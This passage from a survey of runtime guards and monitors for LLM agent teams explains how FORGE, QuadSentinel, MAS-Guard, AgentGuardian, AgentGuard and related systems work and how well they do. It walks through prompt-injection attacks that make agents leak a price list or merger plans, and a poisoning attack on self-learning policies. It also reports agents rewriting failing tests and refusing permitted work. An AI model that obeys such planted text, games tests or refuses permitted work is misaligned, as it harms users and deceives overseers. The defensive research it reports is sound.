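Neither method can make the model perform the duty. MENTOR goes slightly further by preventing an agent from finishing while a duty is open, but it has to lift this block after a set number of calls, or an agent that never performed the duty would run forever.

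Xiao and colleagues ran ContrAgent live on SOPBench, a benchmark with written procedures for seven kinds of service, such as banks and hotels. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 91% of permitted tasks without a guard and 90% with ContrAgent. The share of forbidden tasks they left undone rose from 32% to 98%. With the procedure in the prompt, agents left 94% of forbidden tasks undone but completed only 64% of permitted ones. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of forbidden tasks left undone fell to 45% with the procedure in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent.

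The rules did much worse in a second test. Xiao and colleagues applied them to recordings from 23 models and detected about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. They attribute nearly all the misses to requirements that their rules didn't cover. False blocks occurred in under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models and in at most 4.5% for the other four. Both tests measure whether the guard stops forbidden actions, so neither shows how often a reminder gets an agent to perform an overdue duty.

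### Several agents writing to shared state

When agents work from shared records, one agent can mislead the others by writing a false value, such as "review passed", without calling a forbidden tool. The protocol in *XFlow* therefore controls who may write each shared value and when the others may rely on it.

When an agent writes a value, XFlow first treats it as a proposal. It validates the value by checking its format and whether the agent had permission to write it. Once the value meets a further condition, such as a person's approval, it becomes committed and later steps may use it. In one example, only the writer may propose a draft, only the reviewer may propose that the review has passed, and a human must approve that result before a publisher takes over. When a committed value changes, XFlow recalculates everything that depends on it. In the payment protocol, write permissions like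 these would stop the Payer from recording an approval in the Approver's name.

Li and colleagues tested XFlow on τ³-bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark, with two models and three kinds of task. Compliance with the policy rose in all six combinations of model and task. The largest gain was on telecom tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 63.7% to 100%, while Qwen3.5-9B reached only 82.5% on the same tasks. Task success stayed level or rose in four combinations and fell by about two percentage points on retail tasks with both models. These runs used one agent per customer, so they tested how well XFlow controls tool calls but not whether it keeps one agent's error from spreading to others.

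## Guards on whole teams of agents under attack: QuadSentinel and MAS-Guard

An attacker can get a team of agents to do something forbidden without any single agent breaking a rule. Suppose a company uses a Reader that summarises incoming documents, a Coordinator that assigns work and can open internal files, and a Mailer that sends email. A supplier's brochure contains planted text asking for the company's price list. The Reader includes the request in its summary. The Coordinator mistakes the request for part of its job, opens the price list and passes it to the Mailer, which emails it to the supplier.

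Each agent performed its usual kind of task, and every message went to a permitted recipient in a permitted order. To a monitor that follows only the Mailer, the email looks ordinary. To block it, a guard needs information from the other agents' activity showing that the email contains internal data and that an outsider's text prompted it.

### One graph for every agent's events

FORGE, the monitor presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records all the agents' events in a single graph. Every message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge from one event to a later one means the first may have influenced the second. A tool's result has an edge from the call that produced it, and anything a model writes has an edge from every message in its prompt. FORGE keeps the whole graph in one service, whereas ZipperGen attaches summaries of the past to messages.

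The policy is written in Datalog, a database language whose rules derive new facts from recorded ones. In the rules below, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
tainted(E) :- untrusted_input(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, F), tainted(F).
secret(E)  :- sensitive_input(E).
secret(E)  :- depends_on(E, F), secret(F).
deny(A)    :- external_send(A), tainted(A), secret(A).
```

The second and fourth rules are recursive, so a label passes along any number of edges. A rule that checked only the previous event, or the previous two, would fail as soon as the attacker's request went through one more agent. In the brochure example, the labels spread like this:

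| Event | Depends on | Tainted | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reader receives the brochure | – | yes, marked as untrusted | no |
| 2. Reader sends its summary to Coordinator | 1 | yes | no |
| 3. Coordinator asks for the price list | 2 | yes | no |
| 4. File system returns the price list | 3 | yes | yes, marked as sensitive |
| 5. Coordinator sends the list to Mailer | 2, 4 | yes | yes |
| 6. Mailer tries to email the supplier | 5 | yes | yes |

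Event 6 is an external email with both labels, so FORGE blocks it before it is sent. The price list is genuine but counts as tainted because the planted text led to the request for it.

Agents run in parallel, so FORGE could reach a decision before the record of event 4 had arrived. To prevent this, every update to the graph has a sequence number, and each request for a decision specifies how far the record must extend to include everything that could have influenced the action. The rule engine waits only until it has caught up to that point. Like ZipperGen's merge guard, it can therefore miss the withdrawal of an approval if that information has not yet reached the acting agent.

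The graph also helps enforce rules unrelated to secrets. In a demonstration, the policy let a coding agent publish code only if every recent edit had a path in the graph to a passing security scan. An edit made after the scan has no such path, so the agent must scan again. A guard that checked only whether a scan had taken place would accept the earlier one.

FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the rules derive a denial for it. This requires complete mediation, in Schneider's sense, and accurate records. The guarantee does not cover code that bypasses the libraries FORGE hooks into by opening its own network connection, or a brochure that nobody has marked as untrusted.

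### What the dependency rules stopped and what they cost

In one test, a GPT-4.1-mini agent had to summarise a document about another company. The document ended with instructions, disguised as a system update, to send top-secret merger plans to an outside auditor, supposedly for a compliance audit. With only a prompt against such disclosures, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them and still completed a harmless emailing task every time.

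A second test used MALADE, a team of agents that assesses whether drugs cause particular health problems. An agent had to get approval in each new session before querying a US government drug database. In 15 runs, the agents made 40 unapproved queries without FORGE and none with it, because the agent registered for approval and tried again after each block. All 15 final answers were correct with or without FORGE, which increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds. The attack test had only one agent and the team test had no attacker, so neither reproduces the brochure relay.

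The drawback was much larger on AgentDojo, a sandboxed benchmark in which tool-using agents face prompt injection. In all four rows below, the agent ran on GPT-4o and received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added guard | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| List of tools chosen for the task by a model | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
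| FORGE with an information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with a provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The information-flow policy comes from an earlier system called FIDES. It forbids consequential actions once untrusted text has entered the agent's context, which rules out much ordinary work. The provenance policy is less strict. Provenance is the record of where a value used in an action came from, and the policy checks whether the user requested the action's effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. An agent that has read a hostile web page can therefore still pay a bill the user asked it to pay. Even so, the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks was 21 percentage points lower than with the reminder alone.

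FORGE can call a language model from inside a Datalog rule when the rule depends on what a message means. In a demonstration with the assistant framework OpenClaw, a manager's agent asked whether Alex was free that week. The first reply mentioned doctor's appointments and stress over a failed pitch. A model flagged it for giving reasons, and a second reply, written without access to the underlying notes, gave only days and times. The rule's logic is exact, but the model could still miss a cleverly worded reason.

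### QuadSentinel: formal rules with a model as referee

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QUADSENTINEL*, rely on models much more heavily. Before the agents start, GPT-4o splits a written policy into predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the current situation, and rules that combine them. For example, "do not publish sensitive information" becomes

¬(sensitive_info ∧ publish_content),

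meaning that the two predicates must never both be true. An expert can review the translation, but this step is optional.

Four components then examine every message between agents and every action. The state tracker selects the five predicates most similar in meaning to the new event, adds any that the rules for the requested tool need, and uses a model to judge which are true. All other predicates keep their old values. The threat watcher gives each agent a suspicion level from 0 to 4, which rises after suspicious behaviour and falls after clearly safe behaviour. The policy verifier inserts the predicates' values into the rules and reports which rules are broken. The referee decides whether to block the event, taking the suspicion level into account. A small model makes the first decision, and a larger one reviews any denial.

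The referee can allow an action that breaks a rule. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a summary of information about dark-net markets. The state tracker marks the agent as engaging in illegal activity because of the words in the request, which breaks a rule. The referee allows the search because reading about a market is not the same as trading on it. That decision is sensible, but it means that, unlike in FORGE, a proven violation doesn't guarantee a block.

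In the brochure example, QuadSentinel could stop the Reader's summary before it reached the Coordinator if the state tracker recognised the planted request. If the Reader had reworded the request as "the supplier would like our current price list", the tracker might find nothing suspicious. FORGE's taint label would survive the rewording, but QuadSentinel does not require anyone to mark the brochure as untrusted in advance.

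Yang and colleagues compare QuadSentinel with ShieldAgent, an earlier guard that also extracts rules from written policies. ShieldAgent checks these rules only when an agent calls a tool, and it estimates the probability that the action is safe. Both guards supervised the same agent on ST-WebAgentBench, a set of office tasks on websites. QuadSentinel had higher accuracy than ShieldAgent (93.6% vs. 91.1%) and a lower false-block rate (3.4% vs. 4.4%), and it caught about ten percentage points more of the violations.

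On AgentHarm, which mixes harmful requests with harmless counterparts, QuadSentinel had a false-block rate of 2.3%, compared with 3.9% for ShieldAgent. But QuadSentinel supervised a team of agents called Magentic-One, while ShieldAgent supervised a single model, so the guards alone may not explain the difference. The comparison on the other benchmark was like for like but used a single web agent, so neither benchmark isolates the benefit of checking messages between agents, which is the main argument for QuadSentinel's design.

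QuadSentinel added 95% to the agents' token use and 33% to their running time, compared with 186% and 62% for ShieldAgent.

QuadSentinel missed 14.8% of the harmful AgentHarm cases. A version with a single referee and no second review missed none, but it blocked 34.1% of the harmless cases. The second review removed most of those false blocks but also let through the harmful cases that QuadSentinel missed. Checking all the predicates at every step caught no more harmful cases and raised the false-block rate to 7.4%, perhaps because irrelevant predicates gave the referee more chances to make mistakes.

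### MAS-Guard: a charter for each agent

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) combines checks inside each agent with checks on the messages between agents. The inner layer needs access to an agent's runtime, so it can't cover a third-party service that only exchanges messages. Its three model-based checks look for injected instructions in the user's messages, injected instructions in tool results, and tool calls that don't fit the user's request. All three use Gemma-4-26B, whatever model the agent itself runs on.

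For the outer layer, each agent has a charter, which sets out:

- its role and objective
- the message formats it may receive and send
- types of content that must not appear, such as passwords or personal data
- topics it may or may not deal with, described in ordinary language
- capabilities it may or may not use, such as internet access or running code

A separate configuration assigns the charters to agents and lists which agents may contact each other. It also determines whether MAS-Guard responds to a violation by sending the agent feedback, asking the user for confirmation or blocking the event. If checks lead to different responses, MAS-Guard applies the most restrictive one.

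Ordinary code checks routes, formats and declared capabilities, so these checks are deterministic. Checking for prohibited content types may require a pattern search or a model, and checking topics always requires a model. In the brochure example, the routes are all permitted and the messages are all plain text, so the deterministic checks pass. A model would have to detect the planted text or flag the supplier as a recipient the user never named.

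The application's owner is supposed to write the charters. For the experiments, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6-Sol, wrote them from each benchmark's documentation and from sample cases that were not in the test. The charters therefore contained considerable information about the attacks. The ACIArena charters, for instance, prohibited agents from disclosing the invented identity that the benchmark's attackers try to extract. For AgentLeak, a program filled in a new charter for each case, including a list of which data fields the agents could and couldn't share. A company would have to work out that list itself, so the results measure how well MAS-Guard enforces a detailed policy that already exists.

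The six benchmarks gave these results with GPT-5.6-Terra as the agents' model:

| Benchmark | Attack | Success without a guard | Success with MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena (teams) | Malicious instructions spread between agents | 24.0% | 11.0% |
| TAMAS (teams) | Agents are compromised, collude or impersonate others | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| AgentLeak (teams) | Private data leaks through messages, tools or answers | 23.1% | 5.0% |
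| OmniLeak (teams) | Injection makes agents disclose database records | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| OverThink (one agent) | Planted puzzles waste the model's reasoning | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent Security Bench (one agent) | Injection or poisoned memory triggers a malicious tool | 44.6% | 13.2% |
| All cases | | 27.1% | 4.8% |

Overall, attack success fell from 27.1% to 4.8%, a relative reduction of 82.3%. It fell from 30.6% to 4.2% with Muse-Glimmer-30B (an 86.3% reduction) and from 30.9% to 8.8% with Grok-4.3 (71.5%).

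These averages reflect MAS-Guard's effect on single agents more than on teams, because they count every attack equally and more than half of the attacks were on single agents. MAS-Guard still clearly helps teams. On the four team benchmarks alone, attack success with GPT-5.6-Terra fell from about 14% to 5%, a relative reduction of 64%. But roughly four-fifths of the prevented attacks were on the two single-agent benchmarks, and more than half were on OverThink alone.

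Kachuee and colleagues also tested the layers separately and in combination. The inner layer alone reduced overall attack success from 27.1% to 7.8%, and adding the model-based charter checks reduced it to 5.1%. The deterministic checks alone reduced it only to 26.4%, since most attacks used permitted routes and valid formats, as in the brochure example. On ACIArena, the inner layer had almost no effect (23.8%), while the model-based charter checks halved attack success to 12.0%, so the attacks on teams mostly concerned what each agent may tell which others.

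In a typical TAMAS case, an attacker posing as an e-learning director expanded a quiz task for one student into a request for every student's records. The inner layer and the checks on format and capability let the request through. The model-based charter check blocked it because the task didn't authorise access to the other students' records.

FIDES did better than MAS-Guard on two of the team benchmarks, with attack success of 1.2% on ACIArena and 0.0% on AgentLeak. It hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. But it did not reduce attacks on TAMAS, and overall task completion fell from 50.0% to 43.3%.

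MAS-Guard reduced task completion only slightly. Average completion fell from 50.0% to 48.4% with GPT-5.6-Terra, from 50.7% to 50.2% with Muse-Glimmer-30B and from 59.0% to 58.4% with Grok-4.3. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the drop was larger on Agent Security Bench and OmniLeak, at about four percentage points each.

These figures cover only tasks without an attack. In one attacked run, MAS-Guard blocked the user's message because it contained an injected instruction, so the agents never did the legitimate research task in the same message. MAS-Guard also fails open, letting an event through if its checks exceed a time limit (45 seconds in these experiments).

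### Errors in turning prose into rules

All three systems depend on a person or a model to turn a written policy into a form a program can check. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for skills, reusable bundles of instructions and scripts that agents load for particular jobs. A skill's documentation often contains rules such as "validate the file before release". VIGIL has Claude Opus 4.6 translate these rules into a formal language, and a solver then compares them with the trace of the agent's run, much as in Agent-C. To keep the model from inventing things, VIGIL accepts only rules built from actions, argument names and values that occur in the trace. It reports any requirement it cannot express this way.

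On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL, which uses formal rules, caught 69 of the 72 violations and flagged 8 of the 80 legitimate runs. A language model that directly judged each whole run caught 48 violations and flagged 5 legitimate runs. VIGIL's false-block rate of 10% would be hard to tolerate in daily use.

One of the false alarms came from a missing word. The documentation restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translated rule left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved one appointment. The solver correctly found that the run had broken the translated rule, but that rule was not in the documentation.

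The misses had a different cause. In one run, a script created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file, although the policy required an integrity check between the two steps. Both steps happened inside the script, so they never appeared in the trace, and no translation could have helped the guard catch the violation.

The original prose may also be incomplete, and then even a perfect translation will have the same gap. Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills, and 34 of its 44 alerts were real violations. Some of these came from the documentation itself. An NVIDIA workflow set no limit on resubmitting failed jobs, so an agent could keep spending money on processors indefinitely. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

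Reviewers can catch some of these errors. FORGE's developers check that every written requirement has a formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the text. An attentive reviewer should notice the missing "bulk" during the second check. Errors caused by vague words are harder to catch. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a policy forbids deleting "critical system files", and the state tracker wrongly treats a temporary log as critical. An expert then redefines critical files as those in two system folders. This removes the false alarm, but a production database stored anywhere else no longer counts as critical.

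*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a mathematical proof. A language model writes the policy as program code together with a formal specification, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets the specification before the guard is used. A successful proof can rule out programming errors in the guard, but it cannot show that the specification matches what its author intended.

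Suppose a company wants a director to approve any invoice over 1,000, but the specification requires approval only for single payments over 1,000. The verifier can prove that the code always enforces the specification, but an agent can still pay a 2,700 invoice in three instalments of 900 without the director's approval.

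## AgentGuardian and AgentGuard: rules learned from normal runs and from failures

Developers can record what their agents do and derive rules from the recordings, which avoids the risk of mistranslating a written policy. AgentGuardian learns from runs in which agents behaved normally, and AgentGuard learns from runs in which they failed. System administrators have used rules learned from normal behaviour for about twenty years, and their experience shows several of the difficulties.

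### TOMOYO Linux and its four modes

TOMOYO Linux, first released in 2005, restricts what programs on a Linux computer may do. It works inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file or start another program. The guide to TOMOYO Linux defines four modes, which an administrator can set separately for different programs:

| Mode | Response to a request outside the rules | Change to the rules |
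|---|---|---|
| Disabled | Allow | None |
| Learning | Allow | Add a permission for the request |
| Permissive | Allow | None |
| Enforcing | Reject | None |

*TOMOYO Linux* (Harada, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026), a translation of their 2012 paper, describes the usual order of work. The administrator runs the system in learning mode, edits the resulting rules, runs it in permissive mode to find missing permissions, and then switches to enforcing mode.

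Each rule applies to a program with a particular history. A command shell that an administrator opens at the computer's console can have different permissions from one that the web server starts, although both run the same file. An attacker who takes over the web server may therefore be unable to open a shell, even if administrators use one every day.

In a trial on a public web server, the learning period lasted about two weeks, which is too short to include a monthly job or disaster recovery. Harada and colleagues advise administrators to trigger such events deliberately, for example by changing the system clock.

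Rules learned from a short period can also be too narrow. TOMOYO Linux's *How do I enforce policy?* gives the example of a database that had permission to write to a log file called `postgresql-Wed.log`. Shortly after midnight, it tried to create `postgresql-Thu.log`, which no rule allowed. The administrator replaced the day in the rule with TOMOYO's ordinary wildcard, which matches any characters except the slash that separates folders. The new rule therefore covered every day's log but no file in another folder.

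### How AgentGuardian builds a rule

AgentGuardian applies the same approach to agents' tool calls. During a staging period, users give the agents ordinary tasks while AgentGuardian records the runs. It then builds the rules in five steps:

1. It extracts the sequence of tool calls from each run.
2. It combines these sequences into a graph of permitted orders.
3. It converts each call into a list of 150 numbers, called an embedding, so that similar calls have similar lists. Of these numbers, 64 represent the tool's input and 80 represent the agent's stated reasoning, the type of tool and the result. The other six record text lengths, times of day and durations.
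4. It groups similar calls to the same tool into clusters.
5. For each cluster, it sets a range for each numeric attribute and writes patterns for the text of the input.

The patterns are regular expressions, such as `Cars/.*\.txt`, which matches any text that begins with `Cars/` and ends with `.txt`. AgentGuardian drafts the patterns from the beginnings and endings that similar inputs share, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then merges the drafts into a smaller set.

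A call to a tool with input x and attributes a must satisfy the combined rule:

(the path to this tool is permitted) ∧ (R₁(x, a) ∨ R₂(x, a) ∨ … ∨ Rₖ(x, a))

Each R belongs to one cluster and is true if the input matches that cluster's text pattern and all the attributes lie within that cluster's ranges. Suppose that during staging the agent read files from a Cars folder within 10 seconds of the start of a run, and files from an AI folder within 60 seconds. A read from Cars 50 seconds into a run matches the Cars cluster's text pattern but only the AI cluster's time range, so neither R is true and the guard blocks the read.

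AgentGuardian makes this check through LiteLLM, a library that connects agents to language models, so developers don't have to rebuild their agents. If a call breaks the rule, AgentGuardian raises an alert and notifies the model that coordinates the agents, so the run stops. In critical cases, it can terminate the agent.

The numeric ranges apply to the six attributes, not to numbers inside the tool's input. In the payment protocol, the amount would be part of the input text. If requests during staging ranged from 20 to 200, the pattern might accept any two- or three-digit number, so an approval for 900 would pass.

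### Paths that nobody recorded

The formal definition of AgentGuardian's graph connects two tools if one directly followed the other in at least one staging run. Suppose staging contained these two runs:

- open_public_report → summarise → publish
- open_payroll → summarise → save_privately

The graph now has a connection from open_payroll to summarise and another from summarise to publish. A guard that checks only adjacent pairs would therefore accept this run, which never occurred during staging:

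- open_payroll → summarise → publish

Numbering the steps would not help, because summarise comes second in both recordings.

AgentGuardian's sample policy reduces this problem by storing leading contexts, the complete sequences of tools that may come before each call. In the example, the only stored context for publish is open_public_report followed by summarise, so the guard would block an attempt to publish payroll data.

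However, longer contexts require more staging runs. If an agent later opens two different sources before summarising them, the guard will block this harmless order unless a staging run included it. The sample policy allows repeated calls to some tools by marking them as repeatable. As described, it doesn't limit the number of repeats, so an agent that read three files in a row during staging could later read hundreds, at least until it reached a time limit.

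Leading contexts also help less when one tool handles every file. If both runs had used read_file, the permitted context for publish would be read_file followed by summarise. The run would pass the guard's checks that payroll was a permitted file to read and that publish was a permitted next step. To block this run, the guard would need to track where the published text came from, as FORGE does.

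### Patterns that are too wide or too narrow

The AgentGuardian paper includes a sample rule for an agent that reads research files. The rule permits reading only between 07:33 and 20:25, the earliest and latest times in the recordings. According to the caption, the file pattern permits only text files in the Cars and AI folders, and file names in the AI folder must begin with `ai` and end with `-2025`.

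But the printed pattern does not seem to impose that limit. An input has to match only one of its several alternatives, and the last one seems to match any path that ends in `.txt`. If AgentGuardian used the pattern as printed, the agent could read text files in any folder. TOMOYO's ordinary wildcard could not cause this error because it does not match slashes.

The published test cases do not show whether the folder limit worked. In one listed violation, the request named `C:\Program Files` as the folder to use but also contained the invalid email address `gracewilson@@mail`, so the guard could have stopped that run because of either input.

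The restriction to names ending in `-2025` would cause the opposite problem. A new file ending in `-2026` would look like a violation, as Thursday's log did in TOMOYO. An administrator could fix that quickly once an agent reported the block. A pattern that is too wide can go unnoticed for much longer because it produces no false blocks.

The number of staging runs affects this too. AgentGuardian generated patterns for a file-writing tool from 10, 30 and 60 examples. The pattern from 10 examples accepted essentially any text, while the one from 60 was much more restrictive. Extra examples can narrow the rule, even though each one adds something to permit, when the generator needs many examples to find a common structure and otherwise falls back on a pattern that matches everything.

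### Eighty normal runs and twenty violations

The developers tested AgentGuardian on two applications, each with several agents running on GPT-4.1. The Knowledge Assistant finds information on the web and in local files, writes a summary and emails it. The IT Support application diagnoses computer problems and runs commands to fix them. For each application, the developers used 60 normal runs for staging, another 40 normal runs for testing, and 10 adversarial or misleading runs.

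The guard caught 18 of the 20 violations and wrongly blocked 8 of the 80 normal runs. The samples are small, so the table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method:

| Application | Missed violations | 95% interval | False blocks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Assistant | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 5–26% |
| IT Support | 2 of 10 (20%) | 6–51% | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 3–20% |
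| Both | 2 of 20 (10%) | 3–30% | 8 of 80 (10%) | 5–19% |

The true missed-violation rate could thus be as low as 3% or as high as 30%, and the test can't show that the guard works better on one application than on the other. Even at the central estimates, the guard would be a problem in daily use, because if one run in 1,000 contained a violation, fewer than one block in 100 would be justified.

Half of the false blocks involved unusually long inputs or processing times. The developers had allowed most attributes to reach twice their recorded limits, but some inputs were five times longer than expected and some runs took ten times as long. The other false blocks came from legitimate sequences that staging had not covered.

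Another six normal runs failed because GPT-4.1 invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools. AgentGuardian flagged all six, and the developers reasonably counted them as model failures rather than guard failures. For users, though, 14 of the 80 normal runs (17.5%) failed.

The published examples of violations for the Knowledge Assistant include malformed email addresses and a request about the year 2028, both of which format checks can easily catch. The IT Support examples are closer to real attacks. In one, someone complains of a slow computer and asks the agent to list every user on the company's network. Another is a request for an encoded command whose effect the reader can't see.

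A careful attacker would use well-formed inputs. The normal examples include addresses at `company.com`, `gmail.com` and `med.com`, so a pattern that covers them all would probably also accept an attacker's valid address. The developers acknowledge a similar weakness for free text, where regular expressions cannot reliably separate harmless instructions from malicious ones.

### Staging runs that are contaminated or out of date

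AgentGuardian assumes that nobody misleads the agents during staging. TOMOYO's learning mode depends on the same assumption, since a program in that mode gains a permission "by simply requesting the access", according to the TOMOYO Linux policy reference.

To keep abnormal behaviour out of the rules, the AgentGuardian paper suggests that administrators discard rare inputs or review the recordings by hand. Discarding rare inputs would remove a one-time attack, but it would also remove a legitimate year-end task and keep an attack that someone repeated often enough. Manual review avoids these mistakes, but the reviewer must know which behaviour is legitimate, and a learned guard was supposed to reduce the need for that knowledge.

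An agent's own mistakes can also contaminate the recordings, without an attacker. When the developers replaced GPT-4.1 with the weaker GPT-4o mini, model failures on normal tasks rose from 4 to 24 in the Knowledge Assistant and from 2 to 13 in IT Support. They found that smaller models' planning errors entered the staging recordings, which led to worse rules and less accurate detection. The recordings are therefore least reliable for error-prone agents, which most need a guard.

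Clean recordings can also go out of date. For example, a software update may change which files a program needs. The TOMOYO Linux guide recommends relearning the rules from scratch after an update, but warns against switching a live system back to learning mode, which would leave it open to attack. Instead, TOMOYO can hold each unexpected request while an administrator decides whether to reject it, allow it once or add it to the rules. The guide warns that such a request may come from an attacker rather than the update.

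An agent's behaviour can also change because its language model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can alter a hosted model without changing the address programs use to reach it. It cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. A model that starts to phrase its tool inputs differently could trigger many false blocks even if its users' tasks stay the same.

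*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict procedure for monitors that compare agents with a baseline of recorded behaviour. When the provider releases a new model version, the operator suspends the agent, discards the baseline and reinstates the agent only after recording and validating a new baseline. This is safer than using an outdated baseline, but it interrupts service at every release and works only if the operator knows that the model has changed.

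### AgentGuard: fifteen instructions from 461 failures

Rules learned from normal runs are permissions, so anything new is forbidden until someone adds it. Rules learned from failures are prohibitions, so anything new is allowed unless it resembles a past mistake. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, take the latter approach with coding agents. Their rules are instructions that the agent reads before it acts. They don't intercept tool calls or change permissions, so AgentGuard is not a guard in the sense used so far and is closer to TraceFix's prompts-only runtime. (An unrelated system with the same name, mentioned in *guardscope* (2026), does check every tool call.)

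Dai and Wang started from 461 recorded failures on 282 tasks. In each recording, reviewers had already identified the action that went wrong. In one illustration, a user asks an agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, and the agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes. AgentGuard turns the failure into a rule with five parts:

- **When:** the task calls for a fix to the source code, and a test reveals the bug.
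- **Do not:** alter the test to get round the failure.
- **Unless:** the user has asked for a correction to the test.
- **Instead:** repair the code and run the test again.
- **Apply at:** the stages where the agent changes the project and checks the result.

The "unless" part matters because tests are sometimes wrong. Without it, the agent might refuse to correct a faulty test when a user asks.

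AgentGuard then merges rules that restrict the same decision in the same circumstances and require the same response. A general rule replaces a specific one only if it keeps the specific rule's exceptions and doesn't restrict additional legitimate work. This reduced the 461 findings to 15 detailed rules in five groups, such as running commands and changing project files. The agent loads only the rules for the kind of work it is about to do.

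The evaluation used 100 other tasks, each with one step designed to provoke a mistake, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file. The coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without.

| Outcome | Without rules (300 runs) | With rules (300 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 207 (69.0%) | 80 (26.7%) |
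| Correct response to the planted problem | 75 (25.0%) | 188 (62.7%) |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 147 (49.0%) | 126 (42.0%) |
| Unnecessary refusal of legitimate work | 0 | 58 (19.3%) |
| Success on every criterion | 65 (21.7%) | 105 (35.0%) |

The reduction in abnormal runs is large, and the increase in success is statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 5 to 22 percentage points. The rules added only about 4% to the running time. Even with the rules, nearly two-thirds of the runs failed at least one criterion.

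The main drawback was over-refusal. In 58 runs, the agent refused, skipped or abandoned work it could have done safely. Often it should have refused one step and continued with the rest. Completed legitimate work fell from 49% to 42%. This drop is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of up to 17 percentage points. Every task contained a planted problem, so the experiment didn't measure how often the rules would cause refusals in ordinary work.

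Three people judged each run, and their agreement was high (0.87 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect). But the rules were visible in the recordings, so the reviewers could tell which version of the agent they were judging, and high agreement does not rule out a shared bias. All the runs used the same code repository and model. The test tasks were different from those that produced the failures behind the rules, but they came from the same collection and had similar kinds of traps.

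The comparison also doesn't include the same agent with ordinary handwritten advice. Several of the 15 rules are familiar good practice, such as checking the exact target before deleting files and reporting failed tests honestly, so handwritten advice might have produced much of the improvement without any learning from failures.

A real guard could enforce some of these rules, for example by blocking edits to test files unless the user had authorised them. The rule that a report must contain only claims supported by evidence would be much harder to enforce, because the guard would have to interpret both the report and the evidence. Turning the enforceable rules into checks on tool calls might prevent some of the 80 abnormal runs that remained, but Dai and Wang did not test this.

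### One attack, one rule that was too broad

A guard misses violations if a learned permission is too general, and blocks legitimate work if a learned prohibition is too general. An attacker can cause this blocking of legitimate work on purpose, as Noor and Jiang demonstrated against Self-Evolving Defense (SED), which keeps learning rules while agents are in use.

In *Self-Evolving Defense* (SED), Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) use a language model to judge after each run whether the agent did something harmful. If so, SED writes a security rule, stores it and retrieves it for similar tasks later. They report that this reduced the success rate of prompt injections on AgentDojo to 0.42%, compared with 3.7% for the best alternative they tested.

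Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, planted an instruction in AgentDojo's simulated Slack to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly judged the run harmful. SED should have learned to ignore membership changes requested by untrusted text, but it could instead learn a broader rule that treated membership changes themselves as dangerous.

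Before the attack, a Nemotron-based agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. After a single poisoned run, it completed 18. Its performance on unrelated tasks did not change, and all 60 later attempts at the original injection failed, so a test that measured only blocked attacks would not have detected the drop. Later harmless use brought the success rate back to roughly 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory.

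The attack works only if the agent obeys the planted instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted the injections, so SED had no harmful run to learn from. SED's judge sometimes marked legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague from the same company, as harmful. Such a mistake can produce an overly broad rule even without an attack. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

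One attempted remedy gives SED a similar but legitimate example alongside the harmful run when it writes the rule. The other tests each new rule before SED stores it. A model generates eight legitimate requests of the same kind, and the test estimates whether the rule would block them. The test also checks whether the rule distinguishes the user's requests from instructions in untrusted text. If the rule is too broad, SED rewrites it up to twice while trying to keep its protection against the original attack.

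In a second batch of runs, the poisoned Nemotron agent completed 52% of legitimate requests without a remedy, 82% with the matched example and 88% with the test. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b completed 44%, 72% and 60%, so neither remedy was consistently better than the other. Both remedies kept the original injection from succeeding.

The agent refused some legitimate requests because they looked like the attack, even when the learned rule contained the right exception. Narrowing a rule's wording cannot fully solve this problem while the agent relies on its own model to apply the rule.

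## Agent-Sentry and TraceAegis: comparing new tool calls with past runs

A guard that checks only the order of tool calls will miss attacks that use the same tools in the same order as ordinary work. Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Read Dana's email about the budget and send a summary to boss@company.com." The assistant calls read_email and then send_email. If an attacker has planted a line in the email asking for the summary to go to audit@outside.example, an assistant that obeys it makes the same two calls in the same order. Both recipients would probably match a learned pattern for email addresses.

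The difference is where the recipient's address came from. Argument provenance records the source of each value in a tool call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that this allows rules to depend on the tool: a search tool may accept text from any web page, while an email tool may require a recipient that the user supplied or approved.

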